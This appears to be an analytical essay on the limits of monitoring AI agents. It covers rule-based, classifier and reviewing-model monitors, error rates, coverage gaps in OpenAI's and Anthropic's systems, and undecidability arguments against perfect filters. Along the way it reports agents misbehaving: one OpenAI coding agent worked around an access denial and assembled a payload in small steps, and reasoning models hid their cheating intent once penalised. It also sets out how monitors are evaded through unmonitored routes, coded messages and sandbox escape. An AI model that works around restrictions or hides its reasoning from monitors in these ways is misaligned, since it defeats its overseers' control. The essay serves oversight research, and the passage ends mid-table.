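# The limits of monitoring AI systems with configured signals

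## What a configured signal is and what a monitor does with it

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. It can read files, send messages, run programs or move money, and it works through a task in many steps without a person choosing each one. Companies that run agents usually add software that records these steps, compares the record with conditions that people wrote beforehand, and reacts when a condition matches. Such a condition is called a configured signal. It can be a rule, a score threshold or a written instruction to a reviewing model, and a match raises an alert or blocks an action. A monitor is the mechanism that observes the agent's actions while it runs and can raise an alert, pause the agent or stop it.

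The vocabulary of monitoring is still unsettled. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses "monitoring" for any measurement of a system in operation, including field studies and incident tracking. It describes the field's common terminology and validated methods as still in their early stages, and lists identifying deceptive behaviour among the challenges. When someone argues that an agent is safe because it is monitored, the relevant meaning is the narrower one, a mechanism that can intervene during a run.

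An invented example will help. A wholesale firm gives an office agent three tools: the file store, an e-mail account and the payment system. The firm sets three signals:

- a payment above 1,000 euros that no person has approved;
- customer records sent to an address outside the firm;
- a score above 0.8 from a classifier (a program trained on labelled examples) that rates how likely a piece of code is to be malicious.

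### Rules, thresholds and reviewing models

The payment signal is a fixed rule on actions. A program compares the amount with 1,000 euros, looks in the log for an approval, and always gives the same answer for the same input. IMDA, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, suggests signals of this type in its January 2026 framework for AI agents, such as an alert when an agent attempts unauthorised access or repeats a tool call too often within a set time. Rules are easy to run and audit, but the program applies them exactly as written, so two payments of 600 euros to the same account will pass a rule written for single payments.

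The malicious-code signal depends on a number instead. The classifier gives each script the agent writes a score between 0 and 1, and someone at the firm set the threshold at 0.8. A script that scores 0.79 doesn't trigger the signal, and neither does one that scores 0.05.

The number can also come from the agent's past behavior. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) presents a prototype that logs each move an agent makes from one state of its task to another and learns how often one move follows another. It uses those frequencies to keep a running estimate of, for example, the probability that the agent will finish or the number of cycles it still needs. For a bug-fixing agent, a very high expected number of cycles suggests a loop, and the operator can have the software end the run. The software learns its model of the agent, but the signal is still configured, because a developer defines the states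 by hand, lists the properties to check in a configuration file and sets the threshold. In anomaly detection, too, software learns what is usual, but a person decides which features to measure and how large a deviation to flag.

A rule can easily check the domain of an e-mail address, but recognising customer records in a pasted table or a renamed spreadsheet takes something closer to reading. So the firm gives a second language model a written instruction and uses it to judge each outgoing message. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a full-scale version that the AI developer Anthropic built for its coding agent, Claude Code. The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, together with more than twenty default block rules, a short list of exceptions and a description of which systems count as inside the user's organisation. It checks the action against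 the block rules, then against the exceptions, and then checks whether the user authorised this particular action. Under these instructions, a user who types "clean up old branches" has not authorised a mass deletion on the shared server.

Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from the transcript before the reviewing model gets it, so that the agent cannot persuade the model to let it pass. People use a reviewing model because it can handle cases that no one wrote a rule for. But it still looks for what its instructions describe, and it can misread them.

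### Judging an output and watching an action

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) distinguishes two mechanisms that people often conflate when they talk about "guardrails". A guard takes the prompt and the finished output, and either blocks the output or passes it before anyone uses it. A monitor takes the sequence of actions so far and the next action, and either stops the program or lets the action go ahead. Each enforces a policy, which is a set of forbidden outputs or action sequences.

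Suppose the office agent writes a script that makes a payment only after a long, complicated calculation. A guard that reads the script has to predict the payment from the text, whereas a monitor at the payment tool can wait until the script attempts it. Amer and colleagues show that such a monitor can stop every forbidden action without stopping any permitted run, provided that people have named the harmful actions and the monitor observes every action and can stop each one in time. A guard that must predict behaviour from text has no such general guarantee, because some policies are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gets every case right.

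The firm's payment rule meets the three conditions if every payment goes through the logged tool and the approvals in the log are genuine. The malicious-code score is a guard. The e-mail signal is a mixed case, and I think it is the most instructive of the three.

The signal in the monitor fires when a message is sent, but the harm lies in the message's content. The mechanism therefore has to judge the text before delivery, as a guard does.

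When the monitor checks is a separate choice. Claude Code's auto mode checks actions before they run, and the agent waits for a verdict. To keep the wait short, it lets file reads and edits inside the user's project skip the reviewing model. Everything else goes to a fast yes-or-no filter, and only what the filter flags gets a second, slower review with written reasoning.

OpenAI's developer documentation page *Misalignment monitoring* describes the other arrangement. OpenAI's system reviews the model's reasoning and actions asynchronously, while the agent keeps working, and can stop the conversation if it finds a problem. An action may therefore be complete before the system reviews it, and stopping the conversation does not undo it. This is tolerable if the office agent misfiles a document, but much less so if it makes a mistaken payment or sends a mistaken e-mail. IMDA counts payments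 and e-mails as irreversible actions that may call for human approval beforehand.

### One run, from log to response

An employee asks the office agent to pay a haulier's invoice and send the haulier next week's delivery schedule.

A log records each tool call with its time, arguments and result. IMDA advises organisations to decide what they want the log for and to prioritise high-risk activities such as financial transactions, because agents act at machine speed and produce far more records than people can usefully read. This choice limits what signals can detect later, since they cannot match an event that never reached the monitor.

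When the agent opens the invoice, no signal applies. It pays 640 euros, which does not trigger the rule because the amount is below 1,000. It then writes a short script to extract the schedule from a workbook. The classifier scores the script 0.12, and the script runs. Then the agent attaches the entire workbook to the email, including a sheet of customers' names and telephone numbers. The reviewing model detects customer records and an outside address, and blocks the message.

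The firm's staff may receive little information at this point. In OpenAI's system, the notification contains only an identifier, which the developer's software uses to fetch the alert. The alert's stated reason can be blank, and staff must then find the affected work in their own records. OpenAI also warns that a flag shows only that the actions need review and does not prove that the agent went against its instructions.

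The response depends on what the firm has attached to each signal. Under the scale IMDA recommends, low-priority alerts wait for a scheduled review, higher-priority ones can halt the agent until a person has looked, and a catastrophic malfunction calls for termination and a fallback. When Claude Code blocks an action, it sends the agent the reason and an instruction to find a safer path. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops the agent and escalates the case to a person who can decide. If no person is available, it terminates the process. The office agent needs only one retry, in which it exports the schedule as a separate file and sends that. The alert waits for Friday's review.

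### The two errors, and what the monitor never receives

A signal can stay silent on a harmful run or fire on a harmless one. Suppose the firm looks back over 10,000 runs in which the agent wrote code, and suppose it somehow knows that 100 of them were harmful. The counts are invented, for the malicious-code signal at 0.8:

| | Harmful runs (100) | Harmless runs (9,900) |
|---|---|---|
| Signal fired | 70 caught | 99 false alarms |
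| Signal silent | 30 missed | 9,801 rightly passed |

Sensitivity is the share of harmful runs that the monitor flags, here 70 of 100, or 70%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless runs that it flags, here 99 of 9,900, or 1%.

Suppose the firm now lowers the threshold to 0.6. Every run that triggered an alert before still does, and so do runs scoring between 0.6 and 0.8. Misses might fall from 30 to 15 while false alarms rise from 99 to 495, so staff would open 580 alerts to find 85 harmful runs. Raising the threshold to 0.95 might cut false alarms to 10 but leave 60 harmful runs unflagged. With the same classifier, no change in threshold can reduce both misses and false alarms. Reducing both requires a classifier that better separates harmful runs from harmless ones, or another source of information.

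Anthropic's measurements show the same trade-off in a working product. Its fast filter, which is instructed to err on the side of blocking, wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in a test on 10,000 real tool calls. It missed 6.6% of dangerous actions in a set of 52 real cases. Adding the slower second review reduced wrong blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The 17% is less certain than the 0.4% because it represents only about nine of the 52 actions, and a standard 95% interval around it runs from roughly 9% to 30%.

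The 52 cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the sample could not include a dangerous action that nobody noticed. Sensitivity is generally hard to estimate because it requires harmful cases that somebody has already found or staged, whereas a false-alarm rate can be estimated from ordinary traffic, nearly all of which is harmless. Anthropic also staged 1,000 synthetic attempts to smuggle data out, of which the full system missed 5.7%.

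These rates are per action, and a run contains many actions. If errors are independent, a rate of 0.4% per tool call gives a run of 100 calls about a one-in-three chance of at least one wrong block. Anthropic addresses this by limiting the disruption from a wrong block, usually to a single retry.

The table leaves out coverage, the share of the system's activity that the monitor checks. According to OpenAI's documentation, its system monitors requests to covered models made through one programming interface, the Responses API, but automatic stopping works only if the request preserves the conversation's context in certain ways. The system does not monitor requests made through another interface, Chat Completions, though other safety checks still apply. A developer could move an agent from the Responses API to Chat Completions and lose this monitoring without changing any signals.

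Suppose a fifth of the office agent's runs happen on a server that sends nothing to the monitor. If harm is as common on that server as elsewhere, which it may well not be, a signal that catches 70% of the harmful runs it can observe catches 56% of all harmful runs (0.8 × 0.7). Harmful runs on the unmonitored server produce no alerts, so in the alert queue they look the same as harmless runs.

### What a silent log establishes

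In another version of the haulier example, the invoice is a forgery and the account number belongs to a fraudster. The agent still pays 640 euros, which is under the limit. Its script is still harmless and scores 0.12, and it still sends the schedule without any customer records. All three signals work as the firm designed them, but none fires, and the firm loses the money.

To conclude that nothing harmful happened because no configured signal fired, the firm needs three further premises: that the monitor received all the relevant activity, that the signals described every harm that could have occurred, and that each signal matched whenever it should have. In the case of the forged invoice, only the second premise fails, so a more accurate classifier would not have helped. Koohestani states a related limit for runtime verification, which can give strong guarantees about the execution that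 occurred but cannot prove properties of paths nobody observed. Even for the observed path, the guarantee covers only the properties that somebody specified.

People who accept all this still disagree about how to act on it. Those who rely on configured monitoring hold that several layers of well-tuned signals catch enough harm to justify letting agents work, and that a control can be valuable without being flawless. Amer and colleagues represent the view that no detector can recognise all harm, so nobody should make a general promise of perfect enforcement. IMDA's framework supports the view that some risk always remains after the controls, and that the organisation should evaluate it and decide openly whether it can accept it. Others would focus on escalation, with automatic controls settling the clear cases and people deciding the uncertain ones.

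## The case for relying on configured monitoring

The case for relying on configured monitoring starts with bans that a monitor can enforce without error. Models that act as reviewers and further layers of control extend the case to harm that nobody can list as a named action. OpenAI is the clearest example of a company that relies on monitoring in this way, and it runs monitors over its own agents on a very large scale.

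### Bans that a monitor can enforce without error

Amer and colleagues call the set of forbidden action sequences Bad. The empty sequence is never in Bad, so an agent that has done nothing has broken no rule. Any continuation of a forbidden sequence is also forbidden, so later good conduct cannot repair a violation. A monitor is sound if it always stops a run at the step that would make it forbidden, and permissive if it never stops a run that is still permitted. An exact monitor is both sound and permissive. Amer and colleagues state that an exact monitor exists if and only if some algorithm can decide, for every finite sequence, whether it is in Bad.

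For a ban on named actions, that algorithm is a simple look-up. Let H be the set of banned actions, and let Bad contain every sequence in which a member of H occurs. The monitor stops the next action if it is in H and otherwise allows it. A run that is still permitted contains no member of H, so the next action would make it forbidden exactly when that action is in H. The monitor therefore makes neither kind of error.

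The office agent's payment rule is slightly harder to check because whether a payment is allowed depends on what came before it, so the monitor has to keep a list of approvals. Suppose a manager approves 2,400 euros for invoice 17, and the agent then tries to pay 2,400 euros on each of invoices 17 and 18. The monitor allows the first payment because it finds an approval for it, and blocks the second because it finds none.

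As written, the rule still allows two payments of 600 euros to one account. The firm can prevent this by also forbidding any unapproved payment that would bring the total paid to an account within seven days above 1,000 euros. The monitor then has to add up the earlier payments before it allows the next one, and it enforces the new rule as exactly as the old one. Some honest suppliers with two small invoices will have to wait for approval, but this delay results from the rule the firm chose, not from a monitoring error.

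The guarantee needs three conditions:

- People have named the forbidden actions in terms that the monitor records, such as amount, account and approval. "Never pay a fraudster" does not meet this condition, because no entry in the log marks an account holder as a fraudster.
- The monitor observes every action. This fails if somebody gives the agent a browser that is logged in to the bank.
- The monitor can stop each action in time. If the agent sets up a standing order for 900 euros a month, the bank makes the later payments itself, out of the monitor's reach. The firm would have to bring the setting-up of standing orders under the rule.

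A defender of monitoring can answer that meeting these conditions is ordinary engineering. The firm can keep the bank password inside the payment tool, so the agent has no other way to pay. Amer and colleagues similarly favour checking an agent's actions at the point where they leave the system, rather than trying to predict them from what the agent has written.

The guarantee also holds regardless of the agent's capabilities or goals, because the monitor doesn't need to estimate the agent's intentions. A more capable agent could still get a forbidden payment through, but only by breaking one of the conditions, for instance by finding a second route to the bank.

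The monitor in this proof can only stop a run. Amer and colleagues note that monitors that can suppress or insert single actions enforce a larger class of policies. Claude Code uses a form of suppression when it blocks one action and lets the agent try again.

### Checking a run while it happens

Such monitors are generally based on runtime verification, in which someone states a property in a formal language and software checks the program's execution record against it as the program runs. Checking only the run that actually happens is much easier than checking every possible run in advance, because the number of states a program can reach grows explosively with its complexity.

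The payment rule reacts when the agent is already at the forbidden step. Koohestani designed AgentGuard, the prototype that learns how an agent moves between the states of its task, to estimate where a run is heading. It models the agent as a Markov decision process, in which the agent chooses an action in each state and the next state follows with a certain probability. A second program, a probabilistic model checker, uses the learned probabilities to calculate quantities such as the highest probability that the agent will reach a successful fix, the highest probability that it will never write a fix, and the lowest expected number of cycles to completion.

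A model of how often an agent moves from one state to another can warn an operator that a run is likely to go on too long. Suppose, in a simplified case, that a bug-fixing agent starts another cycle with probability *p* at the end of each cycle and finishes with probability 1 − *p*. The expected number of cycles is 1/(1 − *p*). If *p* is 0.75, the agent needs four cycles on average. If the estimate of *p* rises to 0.95, the expected number is 20, and an operator who has set a limit of 10 can have the software end the run before it uses up the budget. A similar calculation could estimate the probability of reaching a harmful state, provided that a developer has defined that state. But a move that the agent has never made has an observed frequency of zero, so a model based only on frequencies gives no warning of it.

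Koohestani presents AgentGuard as a proof of concept and illustrates it on RepairAgent, an existing bug-fixing agent with 14 tools. This supports the claim that developers can add this kind of checking to an existing agent with little change to its code. Koohestani does not measure how many failures the checking prevents, and warns that repeatedly checking the whole model could take a lot of computation for complex agents.

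### From listed actions to described behaviour

Much of what a company wants to prevent can't be specified as a list of named actions. For example, a coding agent may delete a test file because the test is obsolete, or to get its failing code to pass. A log of tool calls would show the same entry for both deletions. To tell them apart, a monitor needs the context and, if possible, the agent's reasons.

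OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) gave reason to think that a reviewing model could supply this judgement. Reasoning models write out their working (a chain of thought) before they act. OpenAI found that they often stated an intention to cheat openly, in phrases such as "Let's hack", and that a second language model could read the text and flag the misbehaviour. OpenAI also argued that it is impractical for a person to review more than 10,000 lines of complex code written by a superior programmer. Defenders of monitoring see a reviewing model as a large improvement on fixed rules, because a single instruction to look for subverted tests can cover methods of subversion that nobody has listed.

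The method works only while agents keep writing down what they are doing. The same research found that penalising a model for thoughts about cheating did not stop most of the cheating and led the model to hide its intent. OpenAI therefore advised developers not to put strong training pressure on the chain of thought.

### OpenAI's record up to March 2026

OpenAI has since applied the method to its own staff's coding agents. These agents are a demanding case for monitoring because they can reach some company systems, inspect the code behind the safeguards and sometimes try to change it. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the monitor uses GPT-5.4 Thinking and receives the full conversation, including the agent's chain of thought, its tool calls and their results. It reviews each interaction within 30 minutes after it ends, assigns a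 category and a severity, and sends suspicious cases to people.

The monitor reviewed tens of millions of runs in five months. No real conversation triggered an alert at the highest severity, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts at moderate severity, many of them from tests in which staff deliberately tried to provoke misbehaviour. Moderate alerts averaged six or seven a day, few enough for people to investigate each one. Staff also did not have to read the vast majority of their colleagues' conversations, which OpenAI counts as a benefit for privacy.

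One case that OpenAI described shows what a reviewing model adds. After an "Access is denied" error, an agent tried several ways around the restriction before switching to a permitted approach. It obscured suspicious content and assembled a payload in small steps, so that no single step looked harmful. A rule that examines one action at a time would find little to match in such a run, but a reviewing model with the full history can connect the steps. OpenAI traced the behaviour partly to the wording of its own instructions to the agent. After it changed the wording, similar incidents became less frequent but did not stop. The monitor was therefore useful even where it prevented nothing at the time, because it helped OpenAI find a cause it could fix.

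OpenAI also compared the monitor's alerts with cases that employees had reported separately. The monitor had flagged every one, as well as others that might have gone unnoticed. This is better evidence than a count of alerts, because the employees found their cases without the monitor's help. A poor monitor would probably have missed some, unless there were very few reports. IT Brief UK's account doesn't give the number. But employees report only what they notice, and those cases may also be easier than average for a reviewing model to catch.

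OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot yet measure with confidence how much the monitor misses in open-ended real traffic, which limits what the absence of top-severity alerts can prove. The latest monitor scored perfectly in a separate test where an agent tried to sabotage code changes, but OpenAI says this test is easier than real use in several respects.

By OpenAI's count, less than 0.1% of the traffic lay outside the monitor, mainly in custom or local set-ups. Even so, 0.1% of ten million runs is 10,000 runs. A company also cannot assume that coverage will stay the same. Outside testers later found that about a tenth of the coding traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*.

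In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with a model card that describes "a substantial decrease" in how well monitors can work from its chain of thought, as The Stack reported in *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. The March results came from earlier models, so the same monitor may catch less in Astra. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

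### The layered system of October 2026

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a larger system that relies less on any single kind of evidence. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised* describes the system's four layers, which OpenAI numbers from 0 to 3.

Layer 0 consists of activation probes, small classifiers that look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity while it runs. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible, which causes many false alarms. At Layer 1, a reviewing model examines the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If it flags something, an investigating agent takes over at Layer 2. This agent can read the available history, reconstruct the order of events and run code in isolation to test the evidence. For sensitive work, Layer 3 compares the conversation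 with evidence from outside it, such as network logs, and decides whether to alert a person.

The probes and the network logs support the case for configured monitoring because neither depends on what the agent chooses to write. If an agent connects to an outside server without mentioning it in its chain of thought, the network log may still record the connection.

Each layer filters the activity it receives and passes only part of it to the next. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose the probes flag 10% of harmless activity, the reviewing model flags 1% of the harmless cases it receives, and the investigating agent wrongly confirms 10% of those. OpenAI also sends the reviewing model a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag. Of a million harmless items, 145,000 would reach the reviewing model, 1,450 would reach the investigating agent, and 145 would lead to an alert, which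 is few enough for people to examine.

The same filtering also removes some harmful items. If the probes catch 95% of harmful items, and the reviewing model and the investigating agent each recognise 90% of those they receive, only about 77% of harmful items lead to an alert. Claude Code's second review likewise led to far fewer wrong blocks but more misses. OpenAI did not publish the actual rates for its system, as Diario TI notes.

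The random sample partly makes up for misses by the probes. If a kind of misbehaviour always escapes them, each occurrence still has a 5% chance of reaching the reviewing model. The chance that at least one occurrence reaches it is about 51% after 14 occurrences and about 95% after 59. The sample is therefore good at exposing a recurring problem but would probably miss a single disastrous event. It is not used for training runs of the most advanced models or for staff use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, because these skip the probes and go straight to the reviewing model.

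Controls that can each prevent the harm separately provide what OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) calls defence in depth: if one layer fails, others can prevent the harm, limit it or alert people. If a sandbox, a closed environment that restricts what an agent can reach, fails in one case in ten and a monitor misses one case in ten, both fail in one case in a hundred, as long as their failures are independent. That is a strong assumption, since an agent skilled enough to escape the sandbox may also be better at evading the monitor. Still, the second control helps unless it fails in every case where the first one does.

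How fast people respond to alerts depends on the type of work. High-priority alerts usually reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes, and some critical alerts pause the work automatically. Business Today reports that in September, when a model reached the internet during training, the system flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI's replay of July's break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, also produced an early alert. But only alerts from the most advanced training runs can page someone at any hour. Because of false alarms, OpenAI has limited most other paging to working hours and switched it off for staff use of Codex, according to Diario TI. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause the activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

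OpenAI has also tried to avoid training models to hide their reasoning from monitors. When a monitor flags an episode in training, OpenAI leaves the model's reward unchanged and keeps the episode in the training data, so the model gains nothing by concealing its reasoning. The drawback is that training does not directly penalise the misbehaviour the monitor found.

Even with these layers, OpenAI does not rely on monitoring alone. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits, in which testers search for misbehaviour, and discusses where each approach falls short.

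### What OpenAI tells outside developers

OpenAI offers a version of its monitoring to companies that build agents on its models. OpenAI says the system can automatically block further steps only if it recognises that a new request continues an earlier conversation, which depends on the earlier context being preserved.

| Type of request | Does the monitor review it? | Can it stop the conversation? |
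|---|---|---|
| Responses API, with a supported way of preserving context | Yes | Yes |
| Responses API, without one | Yes | No, it can only send alerts |
| Chat Completions API | No | No |

Even in the first row, a stop can come too late, because the review runs alongside the agent's work. The alert includes a field that shows whether OpenAI's system registered a block, but OpenAI warns that a positive value does not confirm that the agent stopped. The customer has to check its own records to find out. The alerts are also not a complete audit history, and a flag does not prove wrongdoing by the user or the agent. In this external version, OpenAI's staff do not routinely review flagged cases, so the customer has to review them.

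The API monitor therefore does not meet the conditions for exact enforcement. It does not observe every request and cannot stop every action in time. It also looks for a described behaviour, an agent misinterpreting its user's instructions where the consequences are serious, rather than a named action. It can still be useful, but its value depends on how often it is right. OpenAI advises developers to keep their own safeguards, including human approval for consequential actions. Following this advice, the wholesale firm would keep its payment rule at the payment tool and use OpenAI's monitor for behaviour it cannot write as a rule.

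## The case that no detector can recognise all harm

OpenAI's layers depend mostly on models that read what an agent writes and does. Better models would catch more harm, but for some kinds of harm, no detector can judge every case correctly. The proof builds on results from the 1930s about what algorithms can do. Amer and colleagues apply it to language models and state where it stops applying.

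### When an exact guard exists

Their central theorem concerns guards. It needs three definitions:

- A generator is a procedure that takes a prompt and a seed (which fixes its random choices) and always returns a finite text.
- A policy is a set of forbidden texts. All other texts are permitted.
- A guard is a procedure that takes a prompt and a text and always returns a verdict, block or pass. It may itself be a language model.

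As with monitors, an exact guard is both sound and permissive. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a guard can be sound by blocking everything or permissive by passing everything.

Amer and colleagues prove that when the generator can output any finite text, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable. One direction is immediate, because an algorithm that decides whether a text is forbidden can serve as the guard.

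For the other direction, suppose we have an exact guard and want to know whether a text *w* is forbidden. The guard needs a prompt as well as a text, so we run the generator on every combination of prompt and seed, in a fixed order, until it returns *w*. The search must end because every text is a possible output. The guard's verdict on *w* with that prompt is correct because the guard is exact. The search and the guard together are therefore an algorithm that decides the policy, so if the policy is undecidable, no exact guard exists.

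Any guard for an undecidable policy also makes infinitely many errors. If it were wrong about only 40 texts, adding a table of the correct verdicts for those 40 would turn it into an algorithm that decides the policy, which is impossible. The same argument works for any finite number of errors, so a company that corrects its guard one reported mistake at a time will never correct them all.

Adding detectors doesn't help, because the theorem makes no assumption about how the guard works inside. Ten classifiers and a rule for combining their scores still take a prompt and a text and return a verdict, so together they count as one guard. Randomness doesn't help either. If a randomised guard were right more than half the time on every output, computing its more likely verdict for each output would give an exact guard. An undecidable policy has no exact guard, so every randomised guard for such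 a policy is wrong at least half the time on some output.

The case depends on which policies are undecidable. A ban on a list of phrases is decidable, because a program can scan for them. A ban on false statements is undecidable even for statements about adding and multiplying whole numbers, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no algorithm can separate all the true ones from all the false ones. Agents write and run code, so the most important policies for them are about what a program does.

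### A program that computes first and harms afterwards

Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will finish or run for ever. This is the halting problem, and a short construction turns it into a problem about harm.

Take any computation C that has no effect outside the computer's memory. The wholesale firm's office agent writes a script with two steps:

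1. Run C.
2. When C has finished, pay 5,000 euros to an account that no person has approved.

If C finishes, the script makes the forbidden payment. If C runs for ever, the script never gets to step 2 and does no harm. Suppose a guard could correctly judge whether each script of this form makes the payment. Anyone could then find out whether C finishes by writing the script and giving it to the guard. That would solve the halting problem, so there is no such guard.

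C can be a simple search through the even numbers from 4 upwards that stops when it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The whole script is a few lines long. To judge it correctly, the guard would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have tried and failed to do for more than 250 years. The theorem rules out a guard that is right about every script, but few of the scripts an office agent writes are anything like this one, and a guard may be right about all the ordinary ones.

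Defining harm differently does not avoid the problem. In 1953 H. G. Rice proved that every non-trivial property of what a program computes is undecidable, where non-trivial means that some programs have the property and others lack it. Rice's theorem is about the results that programs return, but a program can do harm without ever returning a result, so Amer and colleagues restate the theorem for the actions a program performs. The proof works the same way, by putting an arbitrary computation in front of a program that has the property. The firm might forbid programs that delete backups, or programs that contact a competitor. No guard can enforce such a rule exactly on all programs, as long as the rule judges programs only by their actions and some programs break it while others do not.

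Amer and colleagues show that a machine with unlimited time can list all the harmful programs, but that no machine can list all the harmless ones. Anyone who runs a harmful program for long enough will eventually see the harmful action, but while none has appeared, they can't tell whether the program is harmless or the action is still to come.

### Viruses and superintelligence

Computer scientists knew of this limit long before language models existed. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, considered a hypothetical detector that correctly decides whether any given program is a virus, meaning a program that infects other programs. Cohen then wrote a program that runs the detector on itself. The program infects other programs if the detector clears it and infects nothing if the detector classifies it as a virus, so either verdict is wrong.

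Cohen also concluded that, in practice, neither defenders nor virus writers can win permanently. Defenders can detect any particular virus with a suitable scheme, such as one that looks for a known first line, but a virus can be written to get past any given scheme, in this case by changing that line.

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) apply the "compute first, harm afterwards" construction to machines far more capable than people. They ask whether containment would be guaranteed even if people had written a perfectly reliable set of control strategies in a precise programming language. They define containment as preventing a machine from acting when there is reason to predict that its program will harm humans, and letting it act otherwise. They prove that no algorithm can make this prediction for every program and input. They then assume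 that a superintelligence could simulate any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world, and conclude that nobody can compute whether to contain it.

That conclusion is less certain than the theorem. Even if no procedure can judge every program, some procedure might still be able to judge one particular machine. The harmful step in the proof is also a single explicit operation, so a monitor that could intercept it would not need to predict anything. A defender of the paper could reply that a superintelligence would do harm in ways nobody had labelled in advance. That is plausible, but computability theory does not settle whether people can name every harm.

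### Why watching helps with actions and not with content

A monitor at the payment tool can block the payment if the script attempts it, so it does not have to determine whether C will finish.

Suppose instead that the office agent e-mails a customer a workbook containing a small program that damages the customer's files when the customer opens the workbook. The firm's log shows one ordinary action, a message with an attachment. The violation lies in what the agent delivers, so the monitor has to judge the content before the message leaves. Amer and colleagues prove that this is exactly as hard as the guard's problem. A run that writes the text *w* and then delivers it is forbidden if and only if *w* is forbidden, so an exact monitor for deliveries would also decide the policy on texts. A monitor on the machine where the harmful step later happens can stop it, but the firm does not control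 its customers' machines.

Cohen found the same regress with viruses. A virus uses ordinary system services, so a detector that monitors behaviour must separate legitimate uses from illegitimate ones. Cohen's example was a compiler, which translates source code into programs a computer can run. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself counts as a virus under Cohen's definition, but only particular inputs turn this ability into an attack. The detector therefore has to classify the inputs, which leads back to the original problem of classifying programs by their appearance.

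Much of what an agent produces is text for people to read. Amer and colleagues extend their theorem to messages that lead a recipient to a harmful action, but only for an idealised recipient who carries out any encoded program exactly, with unlimited time and memory, which no person can do. They state that this result is not a theorem about persuasion, so whether a monitor can recognise manipulative messages remains an empirical question.

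Monitors also have a limit unrelated to undecidable content. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider examined which policies a mechanism can enforce if it watches a single run and can only end it. Such a mechanism cannot use the future of the run or other runs that might have happened. Schneider concluded that it can enforce only safety properties, which require that some identifiable bad thing never happens. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, a later paper by Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, corrected parts of this account. It also includes a condition that corresponds to the one on Amer and colleagues' monitors, that an algorithm can test each finite sequence of actions.

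Several rules that a company might want are not safety properties. Schneider's example from commerce is a rule that a customer who has paid must receive the service. After the payment, a monitor can block the seller's software from doing anything else or end the run, but it cannot make the software deliver the service. Rules against leaking information are not safety properties either. Whether a public message reveals a secret depends partly on what the message would have been if the secret had been different, and a monitor observes only the run that happened.

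Putting a deadline on the duty turns it into a safety property, because a missed deadline is an identifiable bad event. A monitor still may not be able to enforce it. If the office agent must warn customers about a contaminated product within two hours, the monitor can detect when two hours have passed, but it has no action to block, because the violation results from time passing.

### Outputs of limited length

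The most direct reply to the theorem is that real models stop at a maximum length, and Amer and colleagues accept this. If no output is longer than *n* characters, only finitely many outputs exist, so a finite table could list all the forbidden ones. A guard that looks up each output in this table would catch every forbidden output and no others.

Producing the table is difficult. With 50 different characters and exactly 1,000 places, there are about 10^1699 possible texts. A compact rule might replace the table for a particular policy, and the proof does not show that running this rule would take much computation. But for an undecidable policy, no algorithm can take any given length *n* and construct a correct guard for texts of that length. If one could, it would be possible to decide any text *w* by constructing the guard for its length and applying it, which would make the policy decidable.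 The Goldbach script, for example, is short, so the correct table for its length contains a verdict on it, but knowing that the table exists is not enough to work out the verdict.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, also apply Rice's theorem to filters on language models, but concede that it does not strictly apply to machines with limited memory and outputs. They therefore give a separate argument for outputs of limited length, which starts from the idea that a forbidden text remains harmful when encoded if the recipient can decode it.

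Suppose a model can send only four messages, of which A and B are permitted and C and D are forbidden. The user and the model may have agreed on a code in which A stands for C and B stands for D. A strict guard cannot rule out that A means C, so it has to block A, and it has to block B for the same reason. Glukhov and colleagues prove more generally that if the user may know any such code and the model can apply it, a strict guard must permit either every message or none.

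This would require the wholesale firm to block "The lorry arrives on Tuesday" because it might be a prearranged signal. The proof is valid, but few companies would adopt a standard this strict. The proof also assumes that the model can carry out any transformation the user requests, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that existing models may not be able to. Finally, it covers only filters that judge outputs alone. If the user explains the code in the prompt, a guard that reads the prompt can try to decode the reply.

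Amer and colleagues point out that the two results on bounded outputs do not contradict each other. In their result, the policy is a fixed set of texts. In the argument of Glukhov and colleagues, whether a text is forbidden depends on what the recipient can decode, which the guard doesn't know.

### Filters that exist but take too long

A guard may exist in principle and still be too slow to use. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) study this problem in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. Their results depend on unproven cryptographic assumptions.

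The main assumption is that time-lock puzzles exist. A sender can produce one quickly, but solving it takes at least a set amount of computation. The peer-reviewed version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), also names one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse.

Under these assumptions, they prove one result about prompts and one about outputs:

| | Filter on prompts | Filter on outputs |
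|---|---|---|
| How much computation the filter may use | Much less than the model | More than the model, within limits that keep cryptography secure |
| What the proof establishes | For any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there are a model and harmful prompts that the filter cannot tell from the harmless ones | For any model, there are a similarly fast model and a measure of harm for which the filter cannot tell harmful outputs from the original model's outputs |
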